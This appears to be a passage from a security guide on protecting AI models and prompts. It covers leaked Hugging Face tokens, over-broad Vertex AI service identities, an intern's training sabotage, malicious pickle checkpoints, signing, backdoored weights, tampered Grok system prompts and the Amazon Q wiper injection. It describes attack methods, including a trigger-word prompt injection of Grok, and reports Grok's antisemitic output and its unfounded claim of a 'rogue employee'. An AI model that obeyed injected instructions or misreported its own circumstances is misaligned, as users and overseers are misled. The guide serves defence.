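Hugging Face's tokens all begin with the same short prefix, which makes them easy to find with a pattern search. GitHub's search found about 2,400 matches but displayed only the first 100. Lasso's team got around this limit by running many narrower searches, each for tokens with a different pair of letters after the prefix. Hugging Face's own search did not accept patterns, so the team searched it for fragments of tokens.

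Many of the strings had probably expired or were never real tokens. The team submitted each one to a Hub service called "whoami", which reports whether a token works, who owns it, which organisations the owner belongs to and with what permissions. It also gave the team email addresses for warning the owners.

| What Lasso found | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid tokens | 1,681 |
| Organisations whose accounts they reached | 723 |
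| Tokens with write permission | 655 |
| Tokens with write permission in an organisation | 77 |
| Private models within reach | More than 10,000 |
| Popular datasets the team could have altered | 14 |

About 39% of the tokens gave write access, but only 77 of them, fewer than 5% of the total, gave write access to an organisation's repositories. The tokens therefore probably gave only read access to most of the 723 organisations. An attacker could still have done great damage with the 77, because some gave write access to the organisations behind three widely used families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience Workshop's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia.

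To demonstrate its access, the team created a new repository called "test" in Meta's organisation. This is weak evidence that it could modify Llama 2, because a contributor can also create repositories without being able to modify that model. Lanyado nevertheless claims full read and write access, presumably because "whoami" had returned the owner's role. He does not report trying to alter an existing model.

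The Lasso team also tested an older type of token that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had announced the retirement of these tokens, and its Python library refused to log in with them. But this check ran on the user's computer, where any user could remove it. The researchers changed a few lines in their copy of the library, found that the Hub still accepted the tokens for reading, and used one to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard about them.

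### Why a write token is usually worse

A leaked read token to a private model harms the model's owner, but a leaked write token to a popular public model puts everyone who downloads it at risk. The attacker can use the write token to upload an altered file under the model's usual name. Programs that request the model by name receive the newest version unless their developers have specified an earlier one, so a company can install the attacker's model when it sets up a server, even if nobody there makes a mistake.

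An altered model file may contain malicious code, or its weights may produce harmful answers to certain requests. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for dangerous code in pickle files, a format that can run commands when a program loads it. Those scans are unlikely to catch harmful weights, which are only numbers. A signature from the original developer would expose the substitution if people who download the model check it.

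Theft can be worse than tampering. An owner who notices that a model has been replaced can restore the previous version in minutes, but cannot undo a theft. A laboratory whose main asset is an unreleased model might prefer vandalism of its public model to theft of the unreleased one. However, a write token also grants read access, so a laboratory that leaks one may suffer both.

### The Spaces secrets, 2024

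In May 2024, Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reported unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. Spaces has a place outside the code for secrets such as tokens and passwords to other services, and Hugging Face suspected that somebody had obtained some of them. It did not say how many, and TechTarget titled its article *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. The tokens Lasso found had leaked because people put them in code, but these secrets were stored separately, so searching public code would not have revealed this leak.

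Hugging Face revoked a number of tokens, emailed their owners and advised everyone to replace their keys. It put the Spaces secrets under a key management service, which controls the encryption keys separately, and extended its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. It also removed organisation tokens. Several people could share one, so a log could show which organisation had made a request but not who in it was responsible.

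Hugging Face made fine-grained tokens the default and promised to retire the older read and write tokens "in the near future", once the new type could do everything they did. In August 2026 its documentation still listed both the old and new types. Retiring the older tokens would break every script that uses them, which may explain the delay.

Paying organisations can refuse them in the meantime. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* offers three policies:

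| Policy | Read and write tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Accepted | Accepted |
| Fine-grained only | Refused | Accepted |
| Administrator approval | Refused | Accepted after approval |

Under the strictest policy, tokens that administrators create for themselves are exempt from approval, although a leaked administrator's token can do the most harm. A second administrator would have to check these tokens separately.

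### Searching for secrets before somebody else does

In September 2024, Hugging Face announced that it would use a program called TruffleHog to search every upload for secrets. The program looks for strings that resemble passwords or tokens, then tries them with the service that issued them. If one works, Hugging Face emails the user, who can turn these emails off. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* warns that a string that fails the test may still be a live secret, since a network error can make the test fail.

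A company's secrets may also leak in places it doesn't check. In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found that 65% of those examined had leaked working secrets. Wiz searched old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, and employees' personal accounts. One company with no public repositories and 14 members had still leaked a secret.

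The 65% figure includes every company with at least one working leaked secret, whether or not that secret exposed model weights. Some leaks did expose weights. At one company, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either never arrived or got no reply. GitHub has since made it easier for employers to spot leaks in personal accounts. Its *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) describes alerts that link a leaked secret to a company through an employee's account or work email address.

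In the summer of 2026, Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog, carried out the largest search so far, checking the Hugging Face Hub's public datasets for working credentials. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 787 live Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organisation. The total is lower than Lasso's, but Lasso searched code rather than datasets, so the difference does not show that users have become more careful.

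An emailed warning about a leaked token may not reach its owner, because Hugging Face emails the person who uploaded the file. About 700 of the tokens Ayrey found had leaked elsewhere before somebody collected them with other text and published them in a dataset, while only 63 had been uploaded by their owners. In most of these cases, then, the person emailed did not own the token and may never have heard of its owner. Deleting the token from one dataset also does little good if others have copied it. Ayrey found one key, for a different service, in 1,131 datasets.

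Cancelling a leaked token makes every copy of it useless. In 2023 Lanyado noted that GitHub already cancelled its own tokens when they appeared in public repositories, and urged Hugging Face to do something similar. According to Ayrey, Hugging Face now does so automatically, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. For everyone else, it lets anyone who finds a token cancel it without logging in. The cancellation service returns the same response whether or not the token was real, so nobody can use it to test stolen tokens.

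### The breach of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been broken into. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's models were behind the break-in.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the break-in exposed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published software packages were clean. It had not yet established whether the breach affected customers' data. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company later identified five affected customer datasets, but cautions that this number does not measure how far the intrusion reached.

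Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens too and to review recent activity on their accounts. In its notice, Hugging Face did not say that anyone had taken users' tokens. Replacing a token is less trouble than finding out later that somebody had it, and the review matters because a new token does not undo changes made with the old one.

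### Expiry and rotation

Rotation means replacing a secret and cancelling the old one. In July 2026 it depended on users reading a notice and acting on it. An expiry date disables a leaked token even if nobody knows about the leak. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) explains that administrators on GitHub can set a maximum token lifetime of 1 to 366 days. They can set a shorter limit for GitHub's older, broader type of token.

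Hugging Face's guide to user tokens mentions no such setting. The company issues short-lived tokens in some situations. Since June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), an automated publishing job can prove its identity to the Hub without a stored token and receive a temporary one for that run. The Hub's storage system also uses temporary tokens, which cannot do more than the Hub token used to request them. These storage tokens are less help if the Hub token itself leaks, because whoever finds it can request more.

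### One leaked token, configured three ways

Suppose the small laboratory publishes a popular model called *Open* and keeps an unreleased one called *Next* in a private repository, along with its fine-tuning data. An engineer there has the write role and also belongs to her old university group's organisation. She writes a short program to download *Next* for testing. At 09:00 on Monday she accidentally publishes the program on GitHub with a token in it, and a stranger finds it at noon.

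She could have used a write token, a read token, or a fine-grained token that can only read *Next*. The laboratory replaces the fine-grained token every day at midnight because Hugging Face doesn't offer an expiry date for it.

| What the stranger tries | Write token | Read token | Fine-grained token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download *Next* | Works | Works | Works until midnight |
| Download the fine-tuning data | Works | Works | Fails |
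| Download the university group's private models | Works | Works | Fails |
| Replace or delete *Open* | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Use the token three weeks later | Works unless somebody has revoked it | Works unless somebody has revoked it | Fails |

The program only needed to download *Next*, so the fine-grained token would have worked as well as the others. Someone who found that token on the first day could still have downloaded *Next*, but its limited scope would have restricted what else they could reach. Expiry only helps against people who find a token late, for example in an old dataset.

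If the engineer had leaked one of the broader tokens, the laboratory would also need to cancel it the right way. An administrator on the Enterprise plan can revoke a token's access to the laboratory's organisation, but the token would still give access to the university group's models. Cancelling it through the public service or from the engineer's own settings disables it everywhere. If it were the write token, somebody would also have to check whether the stranger had changed *Open* before it was cancelled.

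The fine-grained token is less flexible. If the engineer later extends her program to use the fine-tuning data, the download will fail until she adds that dataset to the token's scope. She may be tempted to choose a broader scope instead. Since July 2026, Hugging Face has made that easy by offering ready-made settings that range from "Read-Only" to "Full Access" (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). A "Full Access" token would satisfy a policy that accepts only fine-grained tokens, but a stranger who found it could do far more than download *Next*.

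## Training jobs with too much access at Google Cloud and ByteDance

A training job usually runs under a service account, which may be able to open files that the engineer who started the job cannot. In November 2024 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. Anyone with permission to start a training job could use it to read and overwrite every storage bucket in the same project. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, confirmed that an intern had sabotaged model training there.

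### How a fine-tuning job runs

Suppose the fine-tuning engineer at the small laboratory wants to adapt a base model so that it answers customers' questions. Her job goes through five steps:

1. She submits a request that names the program to run, the base model, the data and the place for the result.
2. The platform checks that she has permission to start jobs.
3. The platform starts a machine and attaches a service account to it. Any program on that machine can obtain a temporary access token for the account.
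4. Her program uses the token to read the base model and the data. The storage system checks the service account's permissions and ignores hers.
5. The program trains the model, writes an adapter and stops.

Since she also wrote the program, she can make the service account read anything its permissions cover. If P(*x*) is the set of permissions that *x* holds, then

what the engineer can reach = P(engineer) ∪ P(service account)

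Azure's user delegation links do the opposite and grant only the permissions that both the link and the user who signed it have. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that lets a less privileged user act with its permissions.

It often makes sense to give a job permissions that its user lacks. For example, the laboratory may want the engineer to train on a base checkpoint without being able to copy it to her laptop. This works if the job runs a fixed program that returns only the adapter, but not if she can supply her own code, as researchers usually need to do.

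### What Unit 42 found in 2024

Google Cloud groups a customer's buckets, databases and models into projects. Vertex AI does much of its work in separate projects that Google runs on the customer's behalf, so its programs need an identity with which to reach the customer's files. Google creates these identities itself and calls many of them service agents. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* examined two of the identities that Vertex AI used by default:

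| Identity | Its task | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Code Service Agent | Run a customer's training code | Every bucket in the customer's project, with permission to create, read, write and delete; every table in BigQuery, Google's database service; the list of service accounts |
| Online prediction account | Run a model after deployment | The files of every other model deployed from the same project, read-only |

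Anyone with permission to create custom jobs could use the training identity. Administrators could easily have considered that permission minor, since its name doesn't refer to buckets or databases.

The serving identity could not create, change or delete anything, but read access is enough for theft. Google's website had disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models, but the researchers copied the models' adapters from buckets that the serving identity could read. Like the check in Hugging Face's Python library, this restriction could be bypassed.

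This fault matters to anyone who deploys a stranger's model. If the model's files contain hostile code, the code runs under the serving identity and can copy all the other models. The small laboratory has the same weakness, because its inference service can read every model in the Registry even when it runs only one.

The Hacker News (2024) names the researchers as Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty. They worked in their own test project and copied models only from there, including some that other teams had deployed. They do not claim to have reached another customer's files, but they did download software images (the packaged programs from which Google starts its machines) from internal Google repositories. They could not work out how far that access extended.

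Google told Unit 42 that it had fixed both problems. Unit 42 does not explain how, and later research on the platform makes it doubtful that the fixes were thorough.

### Later findings on Vertex AI

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (January 2026) found the same training identity attached to another Vertex AI service, which runs Ray, a library for spreading work over many machines. Anyone with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the main machine and use its attached identity to read and write the project's buckets and BigQuery data.

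The identity's role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but Google refused such requests because the identity's own token did not have the scope for them.

Shparaga and Hasson work for XM Cyber, which sells security software. When they reported the problem, Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. The identity that runs customers' code apparently kept its wide access to storage after Google's 2024 changes.

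Unit 42 returned to the platform in March 2026 and tested Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs AI agents. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that an agent's default identity could read every bucket in the customer's project. Beyond that project, the results were mixed:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Private software images from which Google builds Agent Engine | The researchers downloaded them |
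| A restricted Google bucket named in one of the files | Google refused access |
| Changes to Google's production images | Google said separate controls prevent them |
| The customer's Gmail, Calendar and Drive | The token's scope covered them, but by default the identity had no permission to use them |

The last row was a safeguard because Google requires both the scope and the permission. It leaves less room for error than it should, since customers couldn't narrow the scope and one careless grant of the permission would remove the safeguard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026). Unit 42 reports exploiting only its own agent, although that title suggests a real attack.

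Google responded by documenting the identities more clearly and advising customers to replace the default one with their own service account. The advice is sound, but customers who never read it keep the default identity and its broad access.

The most serious of these findings was an attack that required no access to the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) examined Google's tool for uploading models to Vertex AI. Unless the customer named a bucket, the tool derived a name from the project's identifier and region. If a bucket with that name existed, the tool used it without checking who owned it. An outsider who had already created that bucket could receive the customer's model and replace it before Google's service fetched it.

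Most access control checks whether the person making a request may use a resource. Here the customer's own program also needed to check that it was handing the model to the right owner. Hadad confirmed the fault in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the tool. Google added a random part to the name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. Customers who run a copy without the fixes have to update it themselves.

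Hadad also tested what the serving identity could reach and found that it could again read models from other deployments, including a complete model with its trained weights. Either the 2024 fix was incomplete or a later change had allowed the access. Google Cloud's current documentation says that this identity can read the files provided for its own model and warns developers not to rely on any other permissions, but the warning does not prevent a hostile program from using them.

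All of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such faults, and none of them reports a theft from a real customer. Google also has a reasonable argument for broad defaults, because they let a new customer's first job read the data without anyone assigning roles. These defaults become a problem later, when the same project holds ten teams' models and any one job can access all of them.

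### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance's case involved an insider with legitimate access to training. After rumours had spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed in a statement on 19 October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with training in a research project of its advertising technology team. It had dismissed him in August and informed his university and industry associations.

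Online posts claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims seriously exaggerated and said that the sabotage had harmed neither its commercial products nor its large language models.

In November Reuters reported, citing the state-owned *Legal Weekly*, that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The company alleged that he had sabotaged his team's training jobs by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. The sum is far below the rumoured losses, which fits the company's denial, but it is weak evidence of the actual loss because a company may seek less from an individual than it lost.

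Chinese press reports claimed that he had planted damaging code in a model his colleagues shared, so that their results varied for no visible reason. ByteDance's statement did not confirm that method or describe his permissions, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether he had more access than his work required or misused access he needed.

This kind of sabotage can be harder to notice than theft of a product. Training runs often go badly for innocent reasons, and a researcher whose results make no sense will probably suspect her own method before suspecting a colleague. Meanwhile, the sabotaged runs waste computing time, and the team may abandon an idea that works.

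### One identity per job, and writing apart from reading

The simplest improvement at Google Cloud is to attach a separate service account to each job. Each job then has only the permissions it needs, its audit log entries can be told apart from those of other jobs, and an administrator can disable its account without stopping anyone else's work. Google Cloud supports this for training and serving. It gives the example of a project shared by many users, where each user's jobs can read only one bucket or table.

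Google allows at most 20 such accounts per project, region and service, so a busy lab can't create a new one for every run. It could instead create one for each combination of team and dataset, or spread the work over several projects. Batch inference, which runs a model on a large set of stored inputs, still uses Google's service agent to reach storage, even when the customer has configured another account.

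Separate projects limit what a job can access even if somebody forgets to attach an account to it. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the platform's service agents can read a bucket in a different project only after somebody grants them a role there. ("Agent Platform" is the newer name for Vertex AI.) If the small laboratory moved its base checkpoints to a separate project, a job running under the default identity could no longer open them.

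Write access needs more care than read access when several people depend on the same files. A team that trains from a shared checkpoint has to read it, but has no reason to change it. If the press accounts of the ByteDance case are right, a read-only copy of the shared model would have stopped an intern from changing the model, but not from altering the training code, which researchers have to change all the time. The usual defence for code is to have a second person review each change.

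### Checkpoint files that run code

Someone who isn't allowed to start a job may still be able to run code inside one by tampering with a file that the job loads. Many Python programs save models with pickle, the format that made Microsoft's writable models dangerous. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and whoever writes the file can include an instruction that calls a function of their choice with arguments stored in the file.

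As Hadad explains, the function in a poisoned checkpoint runs while the file is loading, before the program can check what it has received. It runs with the permissions of the loading job's service account. In a project with narrow identities, the checkpoint exposes only what that one job can read. Under the default training identity that Unit 42 tested in 2024, it would have exposed every bucket.

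The safetensors format is designed to remove this risk. Each file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. The weights follow as plain numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker can't use one to run code.

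The format covers only the numbers, so a model that comes with its own Python program can still do harm through that program. Training checkpoints are also awkward to convert, because a program needs more than weights to resume an interrupted run. It must also restore its place in the data, the state of its random number generator, and the optimiser, which tracks how to adjust each weight. Pickle saves all of that in one command, which helps explain why teams keep using it.

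PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has loaded pickle files in a restricted mode by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. This mode accepts only approved types of object. It protects less reliably than a format that contains no instructions, because any gap in the restriction could let a file run code. In April 2025 the library's developers disclosed a flaw in earlier versions that let files run code even in restricted mode.

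### Hashes and signatures before loading

A safe format does not show whether somebody has changed the weights. For that, the laboratory needs the hashes and signatures introduced earlier, and it has to check them at the right moment. A large model usually consists of several files, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. The signing program computes a hash *h*ᵢ of each one, lists the names and hashes in a manifest *m*, and signs the manifest with a private key:

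*s* = Sign(*private key*, *m*)

The machine that is about to load the model accepts it if and only if

Verify(*public key*, *m*, *s*) is true, and SHA-256(*f*ᵢ) = *h*ᵢ for every file in *m*

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Signing the manifest instead of each file also prevents a saboteur from combining properly signed files from different versions of the model.

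The serving machine has to check the same copy of the model that it loads. In the upload fault that Hadad found, the customer sent a genuine model and Google's service fetched a false one about two seconds later, so a check at upload would have passed. The swap would have failed if the customer had signed the model before uploading it and the serving machine had verified the signature just before loading.

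The training job should not have access to the private key, since a compromised job with the key can sign whatever it produces. The loading machine also needs to check that the model is the intended version, because an old model with a known weakness still has a valid signature, and somebody could put it back in place of the new one.

Safe formats and signatures cover different attacks, so a laboratory needs both:

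| What the saboteur does | Safetensors only | Signature check only |
|---|---|---|
| Adds code to a weights file after signing | Stops it | Stops it |
| Changes the weights after signing | No effect | Stops it |
| Hides code in a weights file before signing | Stops it | No effect |
| Trains harmful behaviour into the weights before signing | No effect | No effect |

The last row is the hardest to deal with. A saboteur who alters the training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises several years of work on this problem for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Statistical tests on the weights were quick but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful but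 took far more computation.

Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and say they require too much computation. They also report that nobody can yet reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model. They recommend checking where data and models came from, combined with filtering and monitoring during use. Control over who can write to the training data is therefore very important, because an organisation can't count on finding tampering afterwards.

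### A complete permission list for one job

Suppose the small laboratory runs its fine-tuning job on Google Cloud, with Base and Tuning as buckets in one project. The job trains on checkpoint 41 with a set of customer-service examples. The laboratory creates a service account for it with four permissions:

| Permission | Where it applies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `storage.objects.get` | The folder in Base that holds checkpoint 41 | Read the base model |
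| `storage.objects.get` | The folder in Tuning that holds the examples | Read the data |
| `storage.objects.create` | An empty folder in Tuning | Write the adapter |
| `logging.logEntries.create` | The project | Report progress and errors |

The job receives the exact names of its input files, so it doesn't need permission to list the files in a bucket. It also doesn't need permission to fetch its own software image, because the platform does that with a default account. Replacing a file on Google Cloud requires permission to delete as well as to create, and this job doesn't have permission to delete, so it can add an adapter but cannot overwrite one.

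The engineer needs `aiplatform.customJobs.create` to start jobs and `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` on this one service account. The second permission determines which service accounts her jobs can run as. If an administrator granted it for the whole project, her jobs could run as any service account in the project, which would defeat most of the design. The laboratory also removes her permission to add models to the Registry. A small program now adds the adapter after checking that it is in safetensors format and signing it.

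To avoid permission errors, an administrator could instead give the job's account Editor, a role that covers the whole project. Google Cloud's *Find the right predefined roles* advises against using basic roles like Editor in production unless there is no alternative, because they include thousands of permissions across all of Google's services. Google Cloud also notes that administrators can't attach conditions to Editor, so they can't limit it to one folder or make it expire after a week.

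Now suppose the examples came with a poisoned file and an attacker controls the job. Under Google's usual bucket settings, the two designs compare as follows:

| What the attacker tries | Four permissions | Editor |
|---|---|---|
| Read checkpoint 41 and the examples | Works | Works |
| Read the other base checkpoints and customers' data | Fails | Works |
| Write a doctored adapter | Works, but the checking program and the evaluator still have to pass it | Works |
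| Replace or delete an existing checkpoint | Fails | Works |
| Deploy a doctored model to customers | Fails | Works |
| Start another job under a different service account | Fails | Works |

A training job with the Editor role would also bypass the laboratory's rule that nobody may both add a model and release it. The rule applies to people's roles, so the job could do both even if no person had been assigned both powers.

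The narrow list also has a gap. The engineer writes the job's code and can read Tuning, so even without direct access to Base, she could have the job copy checkpoint 41 into its output folder and download it from there. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to fix or review the code, or make the output folder readable only by the checking program. An outside attacker who controls the job could also open the checkpoint, because the job must be able to read it. But the job has no need to contact the internet, so the laboratory can block outgoing connections from the machine, which would make it much harder for the attacker to send the file anywhere.

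## Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt, 2025

Anyone who can edit a chatbot's system prompt can change what it tells every user without touching its weights or training data. In 2025 this happened at least twice at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In February an employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to disregard certain criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. In May a change that xAI called unauthorised made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages after a change that xAI described as a software update.

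### One employee in February, a bypassed review in May

The February instruction required Grok to ignore every source that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it because xAI did not hide the prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder and the head of engineering, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, he also wished the employee had talked to him first.

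Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture. That is a poor explanation, because culture should not have been the only safeguard against unauthorised changes. His wording suggests that the system did not require employees to ask a colleague first.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. People who asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance received long answers about South African farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The next day Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the new instruction may have been to distrust mainstream accounts in general, in which case an edit about one subject also affected Grok's answers about another. The evidence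 for this wording is weak because it comes from Grok's own output.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, says that the company already had a review process for prompt changes and that somebody had "circumvented" it. It does not say who did so or how. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" when users asked, but a chatbot cannot see who edited its prompt.

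Either the review process already existed in February and also failed to stop an employee from acting alone then, or xAI introduced it afterwards and someone bypassed it within three months.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and a team would watch day and night for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

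### The July posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated the software that supplies Grok's bot on X with its instructions. The update restored instructions that the company had retired. Grok began posting antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says the update was live for 16 hours, in an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

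Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces the three passages that xAI blamed. The first told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI identified the passages through ablations, which remove one part at a time to see what changes, and concluded that they had made Grok go along with whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech.

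xAI called the May change "an unauthorized modification" and the July change "an update to an upstream code path". The July account that Engadget quotes mentions no rogue employee and no bypassed review. Most likely the update went through the normal route and nobody noticed what it would do to the prompt, although it is unclear whether a second person had approved it.

In that case, xAI may have kept its promise about review and still had a worse failure than in May. Review stops one person from acting alone, but it is much less effective against a mistake the reviewer cannot see. xAI keeps its published prompts as Jinja templates, which are text files with blanks and conditions that a program processes before the model receives the text. A reviewer might approve a line of code that switches on a condition without reading the paragraph that condition adds to the prompt.

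Even the full text of a system prompt is an imperfect guide to what a model will do. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

Publishing the prompts did not help outsiders review Grok's live prompt in July, because xAI updated the public copy by hand and the two versions differed. Willison (2026) points out that the passage about politically correct people does not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Willison had first blamed a different passage, which was in the public copy.

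Monitoring worked somewhat better. xAI says it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the update stayed live until the afternoon. A night team needs permission to switch the bot off or restore the previous prompt before anyone finds the cause.

xAI blamed the prompt and cleared the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk was less sure. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's extremes through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the model itself (Maginative (2025)). Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small prompt change could not push other companies' models that far. Tighter control of the prompt would probably have prevented the July posts, but it would have left a model that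 was easy to provoke.

### Managing prompts like code

A prompt repository is the versioned store in which an organisation keeps and edits its prompts. Suppose the small laboratory offers its customers an assistant, and an engineer wants it to stop recommending a discontinued product. With the controls that software teams use for code, her edit goes through these steps:

1. She writes the new text in her own copy and proposes it as a change. The official version is on a protected branch, a line of versions that nobody can edit directly.
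2. The repository looks up the named owners of the file, here the evaluator and the head of customer support, and asks one of them to review the change. The engineer can't approve her own work.
3. An automated job assembles the complete prompt as the model will receive it, marks what has changed and tries the assistant on a set of test questions.
4. The owner approves that exact text. If the engineer edits it again, the approval lapses.
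5. The assistant uses the new prompt in 1% of conversations, then in 10%, then in all of them. If the answers get worse, whoever is on duty restores the previous version.

The third step would have helped in July because it shows the reviewer the whole prompt. The test questions would have been more useful in May. If a fault appears in a fraction *q* of answers, the chance that *n* independent test questions reveal it at least once is

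1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 95%. The May fault affected answers on almost any subject, so a few questions would probably have exposed it. The July fault depended on what users had already written, and a test set of polite questions could easily have missed it. The laboratory therefore needs to include some hostile threads in its tests. The 1% stage gives it a second chance to catch such a fault, but only after some customers have seen it.

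People can bypass these steps in several ways. Administrators can often override branch protection, and GitHub's classic branch rules exempt them by default. A reviewer in a hurry may approve a change without reading it. Someone with access to the live servers can edit the prompt there without going through the repository. xAI's word "circumvented" could describe any of these.

To close the last of these gaps, the program that runs the assistant has to check the prompt before using it. Let *r* be the complete prompt, with the customer's own details left blank. The program accepts *r* if and only if the approval log contains a current entry (*h*, *a*, *b*), where *a* is the author and *b* the approver, such that

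SHA-256(*r*) = *h*, *a* ≠ *b*, and *b* ∈ Owners

An edit on the live server changes the hash, and so does a software update that adds retired instructions to the prompt. In both cases, the program rejects the new text and keeps using the last approved version. The program must check against the current hash, because otherwise a complete old prompt would still pass, as an old signed model would. People who can edit prompts must not be able to write to the log.

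The log entry for the engineer's change might look like this:

```
prompt      customer assistant, version 58
hash        <SHA-256 of the complete prompt>
author      <engineer's login>
approver    <head of customer support's login>
reason      product discontinued
tests       300 questions, 0 failures
live from   2026-10-13 10:20 (1% of conversations)
replaces    version 57
```

If the assistant also records which prompt version produced each answer, an investigator can trace a customer's complaint to the two people responsible within minutes. xAI may have had such a record in May, but its public statement included only the time of the change.

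Requiring two people for every edit is a nuisance in a lab with few staff, especially at night. A sensible compromise is to let one person restore an approved version but require two for new text.

These controls cover the system prompt but not everything else the model reads. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer showed that he could give Grok an instruction without needing any permission at xAI. He posted the instruction on X with a made-up word, and Grok followed it whenever a user's question contained that word. Willison describes this as indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model looks up.

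### An outsider's instruction in Amazon Q

In July 2025 somebody outside Amazon inserted a destructive instruction into Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. According to Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that automatically builds the extension held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to write to the extension's public repository without needing an employee's login, and the change went automatically into version 1.84.0.

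Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the inserted commands were meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error prevented them from running. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* says the release reached nearly a million developers, but that figure probably counts everyone who had installed any version of the extension.

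AWS at first played the incident down, saying in its notice of 23 July that somebody had "attempted" a code change and that no users were affected. By 25 July, AWS had revised the notice to admit that the malicious code had shipped with the product. The attacker had meanwhile contacted the news site 404 Media, wanting to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater" (BeyondMachines (2025)).

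A token with read-only access to the code would have prevented this attack, as would a required second reviewer if the rule applied to programs as well as people. Teams often exempt their build systems from this rule, since those systems may need to update a version number without waiting for approval.

### Prompts in code and prompts in a registry

AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean one, but customers who had already installed the bad version had to update it themselves. This is a drawback of shipping instructions inside software. The alternative is a prompt registry, a service that stores prompts by name and version and supplies the current one when the product requests it.

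| | Prompt in the code | Prompt in a registry |
|---|---|---|
| When a change takes effect | At the next software release | When somebody marks the new version as current |
| Who can edit | People who can change the code | Anyone with the right role in the registry, often including staff who don't program |
| Review | The same as for other code | Only if the registry requires it |
| Rollback | Another release | Mark the previous version as current |
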